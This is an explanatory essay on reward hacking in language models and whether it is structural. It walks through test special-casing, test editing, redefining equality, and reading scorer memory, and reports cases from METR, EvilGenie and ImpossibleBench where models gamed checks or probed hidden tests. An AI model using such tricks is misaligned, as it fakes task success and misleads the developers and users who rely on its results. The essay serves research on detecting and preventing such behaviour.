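# What it would mean for reward hacking to be structural rather than contingent

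## How training on outcomes works and how models cheat it

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend and would reject. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a numerical score (the reward), and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. For years the known cases came mostly from video games and simulated robots. Since late 2024 they have also come from large language models, which developers now train on tasks that a computer can check, such as solving mathematics problems and fixing software bugs. Some of these models have learned to pass the check without doing the task.

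Training of this kind is outcome-based: it scores an attempt by its result and takes no account of how the model reached it.

### One round of training

Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a hotel's booking software. A function that counts the nights in a stay returns three for a stay from 27 February to 2 March 2028. The right answer is four, since 2028 is a leap year. The model receives the code and a guest's complaint that quotes those dates. It can open and edit files and run commands, and it hands in the changed code at the end. A hidden test suite, a set of checks that the model cannot see, then runs the function on several stays and compares the results with the right answers. The attempt scores 1 if every result is correct and 0 otherwise.

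*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training algorithm learns from such scores. The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule for choosing the next action. The policy makes several separate attempts at the same bug, and the *verifier*, here the test suite, scores each attempt. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then adjusts the policy to make the actions in above-average attempts more probable and those in below-average attempts less probable. The adjusted policy then attempts the next bug.

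The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a widely used formula for the direction and strength of the adjustment, which it calls the advantage:

advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

DeepSeek-AI sampled sixteen attempts per question. If four of sixteen attempts at the booking bug pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the scores. Wu and colleagues set out to fix this limitation.

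The formula uses only scores, so a pass by trickery earns as much as a pass by skill. A pass also gets a larger advantage when passes are rarer. If only one attempt in a group of sixteen succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, the highest possible for a group of that size. A single successful trick on a bug too hard for the policy to fix honestly would therefore receive the strongest reinforcement available. Large runs also give rare tricks many chances to appear. DeepSeek-AI trained its R1-Zero model for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. In a run of that size, a trick that appears once in ten thousand attempts would appear about five hundred times.

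### Three ways to pass

An attempt at the booking bug can pass because the model corrected the leap-year rule, a real fix that works for every stay.

The model can also leave the faulty rule alone and write a special case for the tests, by adding a line that returns four for a stay from 27 February to 2 March 2028. The model has not seen the test suite, but those dates are in the complaint, so a suite for this bug very probably checks them. If the suite checks no other stay across a leap day, the special case passes, even though a guest who books the same nights in 2032 will still get the wrong bill.

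The model can also edit the tests. If its commands can reach the test files, it can change the expected answer from four to three so that the broken function passes.

Suppose the sixteen attempts divide as follows:

| Attempts | What the model did | Leap-year rule corrected? | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Real fix | Yes | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | Special case | No | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 | Changed the tests | No | 1 | +1.73 |
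| 12 | Failed the tests | No | 0 | −0.58 |

The hotel wants software that counts nights correctly for any stay, which is the *true objective*. The test suite score is the *proxy*, which stands in for the true objective during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), traces hacking to the way a proxy compresses many different behaviours into one number. The table shows a small example, with three behaviours and one score.

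The special case and the altered test are *false positives*, bad solutions that the verifier accepts. They make up half of the four passes. The *exploit rate*, the share of attempts in which an observer finds a hack, is two in sixteen, or 12.5 percent. Some attempts count towards only one of these measures. A special case for the wrong dates would fail the suite but still count towards the exploit rate. A genuine but incomplete repair would be a false positive, though not a hack, if the suite had too few tests to catch the error.

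Researchers have recorded each of these routes in real systems. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with the test cases and testing script in the same folder, and kept some further tests hidden. OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded test answers in one of the 145 problems with sound tests, and in four of the nine whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference fits the arithmetic above, in which tricks matter most where honest work does not pass. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed all the tests, including the hidden ones, with a shortcut that did not solve the problem in general. Gabor and colleagues class such shortcuts as misaligned behaviour, but not as blatant reward hacking.

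*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so that a model could pass only by violating its instructions. On one set of real software bugs, each with a single test value altered, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time. Models wrote special cases for the tests, edited the tests, redefined the "equals" operation so that every comparison came out true, or counted how often the tests had called a function and changed its answer accordingly. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero, though partly because a model can hardly guess a wrong answer it has never seen. It also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable bugs.

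Developers can close the third route fairly directly. The scoring procedure in *CUA-SWE* (2026), a training set-up for agents that repair applications, starts from a clean copy of the software, transfers only permitted edits, rebuilds the application and then runs the tests. This removes changes to the test files but not special cases, which are in the code that the model was supposed to edit. Hiding the tests does not always work either. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

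### What counts as reward hacking, and when

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as a hack if a model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. That definition is used here, with the proxy as the evaluation function. Formal definitions go further by comparing whole policies on both the proxy and the true objective. The requirement of a high score excludes some bad behaviour. In several *EvilGenie* trials, Google's Gemini deleted the test script after its correct solution had already passed. Nobody had asked for the deletion, but it gained the model nothing, and Gabor and colleagues attributed it to a trained habit of tidying up.

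The definition covers hacking both during training and after release, which are easy to confuse. During training, a hack that scores well changes the policy and makes further hacks more likely, but after release the same behaviour usually doesn't change the model, because the model receives no reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues study the behaviour after training. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to complete a set of tasks, one of which came as an empty file. The model read the scoring script, found that the script checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of a nonexistent article.

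Such behaviour is indirect evidence about training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that Anthropic has attributed some of Claude Sonnet 3.7's special-casing of tests to special-casing that earned reward during training. Outsiders can seldom check such a link because they have the finished model but no record of its training. They also cannot assume that every hack after release began as a hack in training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open the possibility that models pick up the tendency from training on reasoning that contained no hacks.

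### The boat race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, December 2016) describes the best-known early case, a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game, however, gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect success in the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it arrived as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

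The program had learned successfully. DeepMind (2020) later explained that the points for targets had changed which policy was best, and that circling was the better one under the rules as written. Unlike in the booking bug, the boat collected its points along the way, so a reward only for finishing the race would have removed this particular hack. The boat race illustrates the gap between a proxy and a true objective, a problem that extends beyond outcome-based training. The program also had no idea what a race is for.

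### METR's findings of June 2025

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported on tests of recent models, chiefly OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The tests used HCAST, where many tasks are scored pass or fail, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems with open-ended scores. An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of its HCAST runs. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, or roughly 30 percent of runs, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggested that the difference might arise because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because those tasks were harder or ran with different supporting software.

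One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3 wrote code that searched the scorer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. The code also disabled a function the scorer needed to measure the running time. The result was correct and appeared to take almost no time.

The counts depend on how METR searched for hacking. On RE-Bench, its staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores. They found hacking in three families of tasks, then read every run in those families and found many more cases, because many attempts to hack had failed. On HCAST, an honest solution can also earn full marks, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs for people to review. To compare the methods, METR applied both to RE-Bench runs by an older model. Together they found five hacks, of which the search for high scores missed two and the monitoring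 model missed one. METR warned that its figures might be well below the true ones.

Deciding what to count as hacking was also hard. In many runs of one task, o3 wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted these runs as hacking because it thought o3 had probably picked up the habit in training, but acknowledged that it is unclear whether trying to read answers that aren't there is cheating.

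When METR showed o3 one of its own plans to hack and asked whether the plan matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. Yet instructions not to hack made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the hacking rates for one task, with twenty runs per wording: 80 percent with the original prompt, 80 percent with a request not to cheat, 70 percent with a request not to reward hack, and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. The rise from 80 to 95 percent is a difference of only three runs, so it is weak evidence that this wording increased hacking.

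Later experiments qualify this. An independent reproduction on the blog of BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, also found that o3 hacked METR's task at a very high rate, but that threatening disqualification reduced that rate substantially. Zhong and colleagues told models to stop and report faulty tests. On one set of impossible problems, this instruction cut o3's hacking rate from above 85 percent to 33 percent, and GPT-5's to 1 percent. Giving a model an acceptable way to give up may reduce hacking more than a prohibition does.

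METR's human testers earned money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had hacked a task the way the models did, though a few had found simpler tricks, such as starting their clock late. Paying for high scores evidently does not make everyone cheat. METR attributed the models' hacking to reinforcement learning, which finds and strengthens whatever earns reward. It thought its tests probably resembled the tasks on which developers had trained the models, though it had not observed that training.

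Models continued to cheat after o3. In June 2026 METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by how long it takes a human, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. For Sol the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

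Other models now cheat rarely, at least on some tests. The AI safety company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, added in November 2026, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) cites the tracker's rates of 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, including crossing boundaries that the agent should respect, so these rates are not directly comparable with METR's.

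Many researchers call reward hacking "structural", which can mean several different things. The update rule partly supports them, because it rewards an altered test exactly as much as a real fix. But the rule doesn't determine which tricks a policy will come across, which of them the verifier will accept, or what else developers will train the model to do. This leaves open whether any training on outcomes would produce models that hack, or only the training that developers have done so far.

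## Three claims behind the word "structural"

To call reward hacking structural is to claim that it would still occur if other things were different, and the claim is definite only once those things are listed. A result is *structural relative to a range of changes* if it still occurs under every change in that range. Suppose a model writes special cases for tests however its developers word the prompt, but stops once they add more tests. Its hacking is structural relative to changes in the prompt, but not to changes in the tests. A claim about a wider range is stronger because any single change in the range that removes the result refutes it.

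### Structural explanation in philosophy

This definition draws on a debate about the social sciences, where some philosophers explain what people do by their choices and others by the arrangements within which they choose. Haslanger (2015), in *What is a (Social) Structural Explanation?*, begins with a dog treat inside a ball. Someone throws it over the lip of a hill, and the treat ends up in a gully. One could trace each movement of the treat, but it is more useful to know that it was in a ball that rolled downhill. That explanation also holds under many changes. The treat would still have reached the gully if the throw had been higher, the wind stronger or the hill a little less steep, but very likely not if it had been inside a cube.

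Haslanger takes another example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give a class of fifty one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful exam and gets the A. She got it because she wrote the best exam in a class that could have only one A. The quality of her exam does not fully explain her grade, because other students may have written original and thoughtful exams too. With three grades and no curve, the class could receive 3<sup>50</sup> combinations of grades, and the curve permits about one in 230 million of them. The single A is structural relative to changes in the students' exams, but Mary's success is not, because different exams could easily have changed who got the A without changing the number of As.

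A training setup may ensure that some hack occurs without determining which one, just as a grading rule can ensure that someone gets the A without determining that it is Mary. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a cycle in which developers discover a hack and patch the reward, and new hacks then appear where nobody was monitoring. Where this happens, the patch changes which hack occurs but not whether hacking occurs. A fair test of a repair therefore counts every remaining hack, including previously unseen kinds.

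*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, online 2008) examines the common assumption that a more detailed explanation is always better, other things being equal. In one of its examples, a sealed glass cracks while the water in it is heating. A detailed explanation is that a particular molecule broke the glass. A less detailed one is that the water was boiling, so another molecule would have broken the glass if that one had missed. Both explanations can be true. Similarly, a developer may correctly trace a hack to a test file that the model could edit, and it may also be true that the model would otherwise have found a different hack. Tracing a hack to a particular mistake therefore does not refute a structural claim. To refute it, the developer has to correct the mistake and find that no other hack takes its place.

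Ross (2023), in *What is social structural explanation?*, criticises Haslanger's idea that a structure explains what a person does because the person is part of it. People are parts of many things, such as families and churches, that explain nothing about the event being explained. Ross instead treats a structure as a cause that limits what other causes can bring about. In one of Haslanger's cases, a factory worker named Jason loses his job because the city cancels the only bus that would get him there on time. Ross adds that if the bus had been running and Jason had chosen not to take it, his choice would explain the job loss.

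The dispute over reward hacking is partly about whether developers had an alternative. Their choices explain the hacking if they could have avoided it with checks they could afford or a different training recipe. But if every affordable option led to hacking, the explanation is the limit on what they could afford.

### The claims stated exactly

Three claims are common in writing about reward hacking. They differ in which changes the hacking is supposed to persist through, and in whether it is supposed to remain possible or to actually keep occurring.

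| Claim | Held fixed | Free to vary | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-principle | Outcome scoring with an imperfect proxy | Spending on checks, the model, the recipe | For every such proxy, some policy could raise its score while doing worse on the true objective | One imperfect outcome proxy that no policy could hack |
| Verifier-cost | Outcome scoring, and the most that developers can pay for checks | The recipe, and how developers spend the money on checks | As models and tasks grow, either exploit rates rise or the price of keeping them low exceeds what developers can pay | Exploit rates that stay low over several generations of models and tasks, at a price developers can pay |
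| Recipe | Outcome scoring and spending on checks | The recipe | Hacking goes away when developers change the training choices of 2024 and 2025 that caused it | Hacking that persists after developers change those choices |

The in-principle claim depends on what "imperfect" means. The claim has content if "imperfect" means that the verifier judges some results wrongly, for instance by accepting a bad solution. It cannot just mean that the proxy's scores differ from the true scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. This proxy still ranks every attempt correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Defining "imperfect" as ranking some pair of policies in the wrong order would make the claim true by definition, because that is what "hackable" means.

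A single false positive can make a test suite hackable. Suppose the only mistake in the test suite for the hotel booking bug is that it accepts the special case for the guest's dates. One policy fixes the bug properly in half its attempts and fails in the rest, so its test score and its true success rate are both 0.5. Another policy writes the special case in 60 percent of its attempts and fails in the rest. Its test score is 0.6 and its true success rate is zero, so the worse policy gets the higher score. This example assumes that a policy can combine behaviours in any proportion. Later papers often cite a theorem by Skalse and colleagues for the in-principle claim, and that theorem also depends on which policies one allows.

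The verifier-cost claim is about what trained models do, so it needs numbers before anyone can test it. "Good enough" has to mean a specific exploit rate, and "more than developers can pay" has to mean a specific share of a budget. A testable version might be that within three generations of models, no developer will keep the exploit rate in training below 1 percent while spending less than a third of its training budget on checks. These figures are illustrative, but without any figures, a defender of the claim could always reply that the checks were not yet good enough or the price not yet too high.

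The recipe claim combines an account of where the hacking came from with a forecast that it will go away. Its weak version is that exploit rates vary with the recipe, while its strong version is that changing the recipe makes hacking disappear without more resources for checks.

The strong version has to specify what counts as a check. A penalty for hacking is part of the recipe, but someone or something has to detect the hack before the penalty can apply. If a developer pays for a second model to read every attempt and lower the score of those that cheat, that model is part of the verifier and its cost counts as spending on checks. A new task mix, a different prompt or a later stage of training on honest examples can change the recipe without adding to spending on checks.

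### How the claims fit together

A proxy can be hackable even if the exploit rate is near zero. Wahi separates the policies a method could in theory represent from those its search can reliably find. A language model usually gives some probability to every text it can write, but that probability may be too small to matter. Suppose a trick appears once in ten million attempts. Over 5.3 million attempts, the size of DeepSeek-AI's R1-Zero run, it has a 59 percent chance of never appearing, if training does not make it more likely along the way. Training cannot reinforce a trick that never appears. The in-principle claim would still be true of that proxy, even though nobody would observe any hacking.

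A low exploit rate is therefore no evidence against the in-principle claim, and proving that claim gives no reason to expect high exploit rates.

The in-principle and verifier-cost claims are also independent of each other. If every imperfect check can be hacked, but one that takes moderate resources keeps hacking very rare, then the in-principle claim is true and the verifier-cost claim is false. If there is an imperfect check that no policy could hack, but it takes more resources than anyone has, then the verifier-cost claim could be true even though the in-principle claim is false.

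The weak recipe claim is consistent with the other two claims. If one recipe leads to hacking in 8 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent, the proxy is hackable under both, and reducing the rate from 2 percent to nearly zero may still be impractical.

The strong recipe claim contradicts the verifier-cost claim. If hacking disappears with no extra spending, then the checks developers already pay for are good enough when they use the right recipe. But the verifier-cost claim is about what happens as models and tasks grow, so a recipe that removed hacking from the models of 2026 and failed on their successors would not refute it. The strong recipe claim is compatible with the in-principle claim, because a proxy can be hackable without the policy hacking it.

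### A free and perfect verifier

If developers had a free verifier that always returned the true value of an attempt, no hack could earn a high score in training. All three claims are compatible with this result. The in-principle claim applies only to imperfect proxies, the verifier-cost claim assumes that good checks are expensive, and under the recipe claim, a better recipe would have no hacking left to remove.

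The case is still useful because it raises the question of whether such a verifier could exist even with unlimited resources. For the booking function, a developer can come close. The calendar repeats every 400 years, or 146,097 days, so testing every possible stay of up to thirty nights takes about 4.4 million cases. An ordinary computer can run these quickly and check the results against a trusted calendar program. But the hotel also wants code that its staff can maintain and a repair that breaks nothing else, and testing dates can't check for either.

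*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, questions whether a perfect verifier is a realistic goal for coding agents. It argues that people often cannot state everything they want until they see a solution that lacks it. It also cites Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no general procedure can decide whether any given program has a particular non-trivial property of behaviour. The theorem does not rule out a complete check of a particular program, such as the booking function. The difficulty of stating what people want is the more serious obstacle, because more computing power does not remove it. This argument supplies a premise that the in-principle claim lacks, namely that every real proxy is imperfect. If every imperfect proxy is hackable, it follows that every real proxy is hackable.

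A perfect verifier in training might also fail to prevent hacking after release. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues allow that models may pick up the tendency from training that contained no hacks. If a model trained only on perfectly checked tasks still exploited weak checks elsewhere, better verifiers would not be a complete remedy. Outcome-based training would be responsible even though the proxy was not at fault, and none of the three claims describes that case.

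### One test suite and stronger models

If developers train ever stronger models against the same test suite for years, the suite stays as hackable as it was at the start. The in-principle claim therefore implies nothing about how the exploit rate will change.

The rate of hacking could rise or fall as models get stronger. A stronger model can find tricks that a weaker one would miss, but it can also solve more tasks honestly, which reduces how strongly training reinforces a trick. If a hack is the only pass among sixteen attempts, it gets the highest possible advantage, +3.87. If fourteen honest attempts also pass, the same hack gets only +0.26. A strong model may therefore gain little from hacking on an easy task, so the verifier-cost claim has to refer to growing tasks as well as growing models.

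The Qwen Team expects the gap between proxy and intention to widen, and concludes that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models become more capable. If harder tasks were added and the exploit rate climbed under every recipe developers tried, that would refute the strong recipe claim. It would not establish the verifier-cost claim, because nobody would have tried to improve the checks. Establishing that claim would require a second experiment, in which developers improve the suite as fast as needed and record the cost.

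### Two laboratories with one verifier

Finally, suppose two laboratories train equally capable models on the same kinds of task, with identical verifiers but different recipes. One model hacks in 12 percent of attempts and the other in 0.5 percent. The identical verifiers can't explain the difference, so the weak recipe claim is true. The strong version also gains support, but its defenders would still have to show that the 0.5 percent rate lasts as the models and tasks grow. If both models hacked in 12 percent of attempts, the weak claim would lose support, but only for the two recipes compared.

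This corresponds to the case in which Jason's bus was running. The laboratory with the high rate could have used the other recipe without needing more checks, so its choice of recipe explains most of its hacking.

Public comparisons between developers fall short of this experiment. In the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 hacked most and two Claude models hacked least. Rates on Gray Swan's tracker also differ widely between developers. These gaps show that high rates are avoidable for a capable model. But developers do not publish enough about their verifiers, or what they spend on them, to show whether a low rate comes from a better recipe, more expensive checks or both.

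### Outcome scoring or any optimised proxy

Many arguments for the in-principle claim apply equally to any imperfect score that a developer optimises, not only to scores based on outcomes. If these arguments are right, replacing outcome scoring would not make hacking impossible, though it could make it rarer.

Process supervision, the main alternative, has the verifier score the steps of an attempt as well as, or instead of, its result. A grader who read each step of the booking repair could reject the line that returns four for the guest's dates, even though the tests pass. The survey by Wang and colleagues suggests this might help because a verifier that scores only the result gives the same score to a sound argument and a fabricated one that reaches the same answer. Scoring the steps can separate them. But a grader's opinion of a step is also a proxy, and a policy could learn to write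 steps that look careful but are not. The survey attributes the problem to the score being imperfect, regardless of its source.

Another alternative is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proposed in 2025. Suppose a model first writes the tests for the booking function, then writes the function, and gets a reward if its code passes its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the reward that arrives at the end, so the model can learn to write easy tests. Under MONA, an overseer scores each step when the model takes it, based on how useful the step seems for the whole task. Later success adds nothing to an earlier step's score, so easy tests get only the overseer's score, which should be low.

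MONA targets hacks that a model spreads over several steps and that an overseer would not approve in advance. Approval is also a proxy, since a single step that deceives the overseer can still earn a high score, and the overseer may undervalue a good step whose purpose is hard to see. If MONA works, changing how training assigns credit can prevent multi-step hacking, so such hacking is not structural relative to that kind of change. This would not affect the in-principle claim about outcome proxies, because MONA does not score steps by their outcomes. A broader claim about all proxies could also survive. MONA bears most directly on how much effort it takes to prevent hacking, since someone or something has to judge every step.

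Hacking can occur even when nobody trains the model. Wahi compares training with two other ways of optimising a score: choosing the best of several answers and revising the prompt. In one case, a revised prompt raised the share of a model's explanations accepted by a judge model from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new prompt had led the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision in identifying defects, which was the actual task, did not change. Scoring explanations instead of final answers therefore gave no protection in this case.

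Choosing among answers can have the same effect. In a numerical example, Wahi gives a poor answer a probability of 0.5 percent and the highest proxy score. A program that draws sixteen answers and keeps the one with the highest score returns the poor answer 7.7 percent of the time, rising to 99.3 percent with a thousand draws. As the number of draws grows, the average true quality of the returned answer rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10.

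These cases suggest that claims about whether hacking is possible should cover any optimised proxy. They do not show that every method leads to the same amount of hacking. In another of Wahi's examples, one method moves a model far from its starting behaviour and another hardly moves it, but the second exploits the proxy's error more because it moves the model towards that error. The amount of hacking depends on where the proxy is wrong and whether the method moves the model there. Outcome scoring could therefore be worse than the alternatives in practice even if all of them can be hacked.

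### Where published positions fall

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", whatever alignment method the developer uses. Part of their argument resembles the in-principle claim, because in their economic model an agent neglects any quality that the evaluation leaves out. But their case that developers cannot close the gap rests on cost. They argue that the work of checking how an agent's tools interact grows faster than evaluation budgets, and they call the spending needed to keep up technically possible but "practically unsustainable". They accept that their result does not hold where an evaluation covers every quality. They consider this possible in formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, but unrealistic for general AI. These points support the verifier-cost claim, but "not a correctable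 bug" suggests the stronger claim that no amount of money would help.

The Qwen Team argues similarly, but in the opposite order. Its introduction cites Skalse and colleagues and calls hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective, which adds a prediction about behaviour to the in-principle claim. The rest of the argument concerns the practical limits of verification. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but cover little of what users want. Judge models also scale and cover more, but stronger models learn to exploit them. Human experts are thorough and hard to fool, but cannot review as many attempts as training requires. The team regards a verifier that is scalable, thorough and hard to game as what is missing, and recommends rebuilding verifiers as models improve.

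The same paper contains the most optimistic statement in this group of works, that well-targeted verification "can effectively suppress reward hacking". In the team's experiments, a judge of task quality and a monitor of the agent's actions cut the rate of bugs "resolved" by hacking from 28.57 to 0.56 percent. This is evidence against any version of the verifier-cost claim in which good checks are already unattainable. It does not support the strong recipe claim, because the team added checks to get the result. The remedy also went beyond scoring outcomes, since the monitor looks at how the agent reached its result. The experiments suggest that developers can correct the hacking of one generation of models if they pay for the verification, but they do not show how the cost of that verification will change.

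Wang and colleagues' survey describes hacking as "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". In their account, many aims are compressed into one number, strong optimisation finds the behaviours that this number scores wrongly, and models and evaluators then adapt to each other. They call this account a hypothesis, which describes the argument better than "inevitable" does. Wahi builds on the same account but denies that compression alone proves that hacking must occur, because one number can contain all the information a task requires. A pass mark for the booking bug doesn't record the difference between two correct repairs, but losing that information harms nobody. Harm requires that the score be wrong about some behaviour and that the optimiser find that behaviour. Wahi's objection shows that compression alone doesn't imply hacking, but it doesn't affect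 the in-principle claim, which is about scores that are wrong about some behaviour.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues describe hacking as a "fundamental challenge" that arises from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Their main evidence comes from four openly available models, each compared before and after such training. The exploit rate rose in all four, by 32 to 170 percent of its starting level. The average rise was 301 percent in coding tests and 43 percent in the others. The increase therefore held across different developers and base models, which makes it structural relative to a small range. But all four trained models came out in 2025, and their developers all used mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Under the recipe claim, such choices are among the causes of hacking. The larger increase on coding tests also fits the weak recipe claim, because it suggests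 that the task mix matters, though the tests cannot show whether the models had hacked similar tasks in training.

None of these papers defends the strong recipe claim. The low exploit rates of some recent models are compatible with it, but a defender would have to show that the models' developers changed their recipes without spending more on checks.

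## Whether every imperfect outcome check can be gamed in principle

Papers that call reward hacking inevitable often rely on a theorem about pairs of reward functions. A reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, and a policy's value is the total reward it collects on average. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the values that policies have under a proxy with the values they have under the true objective. They call the two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies A and B such that

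proxy value of B > proxy value of A, and true value of B < true value of A.

Two reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if they never rank any two of those policies in opposite orders. A tie does not count as opposite ordering, so an unhackable proxy may give the same score to policies that differ in true value.

Their first example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no combination of rooms scores higher than another while leaving more rooms dirty.

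This changes if the robot can choose at random. A robot that cleans the attic and kitchen every day scores 1 point a day on the proxy and cleans two rooms. Another cleans the attic and bedroom on six days out of ten and otherwise does nothing, so it averages 1.2 points and 1.2 rooms a day. The second robot scores higher and cleans less, so the proxy is now hackable.

The first theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It applies to any set of policies that contains an *open* region, meaning a policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same situation,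 because both sets contain open regions.

### Why two different rewards must come apart

The proof depends on a policy's value being linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that situation.

Suppose a model repairs a hotel's booking software. Let *a* be the share of attempts in which the tests pass, and *b* the share in which the model leaves code that the staff can maintain. The proxy is *a*, and the true objective is *a* + *b*. Both shares start at 0.5, so the proxy starts at 0.5 and the true objective at 1.0. If training then raises *a* by 0.1 and lowers *b* by 0.2, the proxy rises to 0.6 and the true objective falls to 0.9.

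Any change that raises *a* and lowers *b* by a larger amount has the same effect. Such changes exist because the proxy grows only with *a*, while the true objective grows equally with *a* and *b*, so the two increase in different directions. Unless two reward functions increase in exactly the same direction, in which case they rank all policies identically, some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. Within the open region, some policy always achieves a small version of that change.

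This guarantee matters because if every repair that passed the tests also left maintainable code, *a* could not rise while *b* fell, and the proxy would be safe even though it omits *b*.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem in a different way. The paper is mainly about agents that plan with a learned, imperfect model of their surroundings, but its proof also covers imperfect rewards. The proof compares the directions in which changing the policy's probabilities increases each of the two values fastest. If these directions differ at any policy in the open region, a small change to the policy can raise one value and lower the other. If they agree throughout the region, the two values rank all policies the same way.

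### When there are only a few policies

The result is different when the set of policies is finite. Suppose the model can do only three things, and does the same thing every time:

| Behaviour | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainable fix | 1 | 1 |
| Messy fix | 1 | 0.6 |
| No fix | 0 | 0 |

The test score does not distinguish between the two fixes, but it never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one. It is therefore an imperfect proxy that none of these three policies can hack.

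According to Skalse and colleagues' second theorem, for any true objective, every finite set with at least two policies that behave differently has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not simply reproduce the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrected this in 2026. If a set has only two policies and their true values differ, no such proxy exists. A proxy that ranks them correctly reproduces the true ranking, one that ranks them wrongly is hackable, and one that gives them the same score is constant. The same problem arises whenever the policies' action frequencies all lie on one straight line, because a proxy can then only increase along the line, decrease along it or stay flat. The corrected theorem excludes these sets. It shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not that the proxy a developer has chosen is suitable.

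Neither theorem fits a language model exactly. A language model picks its words at random, so it can mix behaviours in many proportions, and the theorem for finite sets of behaviours describes it poorly. The theorem for open regions requires that training be able to adjust every probability independently, which is impossible because there are far more possible texts than a model has parameters.

A simpler argument is enough for pass/fail checks. Suppose each result is either good or bad, and the verifier misjudges one result the model can produce. If it accepts a bad result, a policy that produces that result in 60 percent of attempts outscores one that succeeds honestly in 50 percent. If it instead rejects a correct fix, a policy that always writes that fix scores 0, while one that writes an accepted correct fix half the time scores 0.5 despite succeeding half as often. The argument requires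 only that the model can mix a few behaviours.

A verifier that passes everything is imperfect but can't be hacked, because no policy can raise its score. It is also useless for training, because a constant score gives every attempt an advantage of zero. Apart from this exception, every imperfect pass/fail check can be gamed in principle if the model can mix its behaviours.

An imperfect check can be hackable even where the harm is negligible. Suppose a test suite covers 1,000 bugs and its only mistake is to accept a special case for one of them. The proxy is hackable, but a policy that raises its score can lower its true success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety in practice.

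### Hacking as ending up worse than the start

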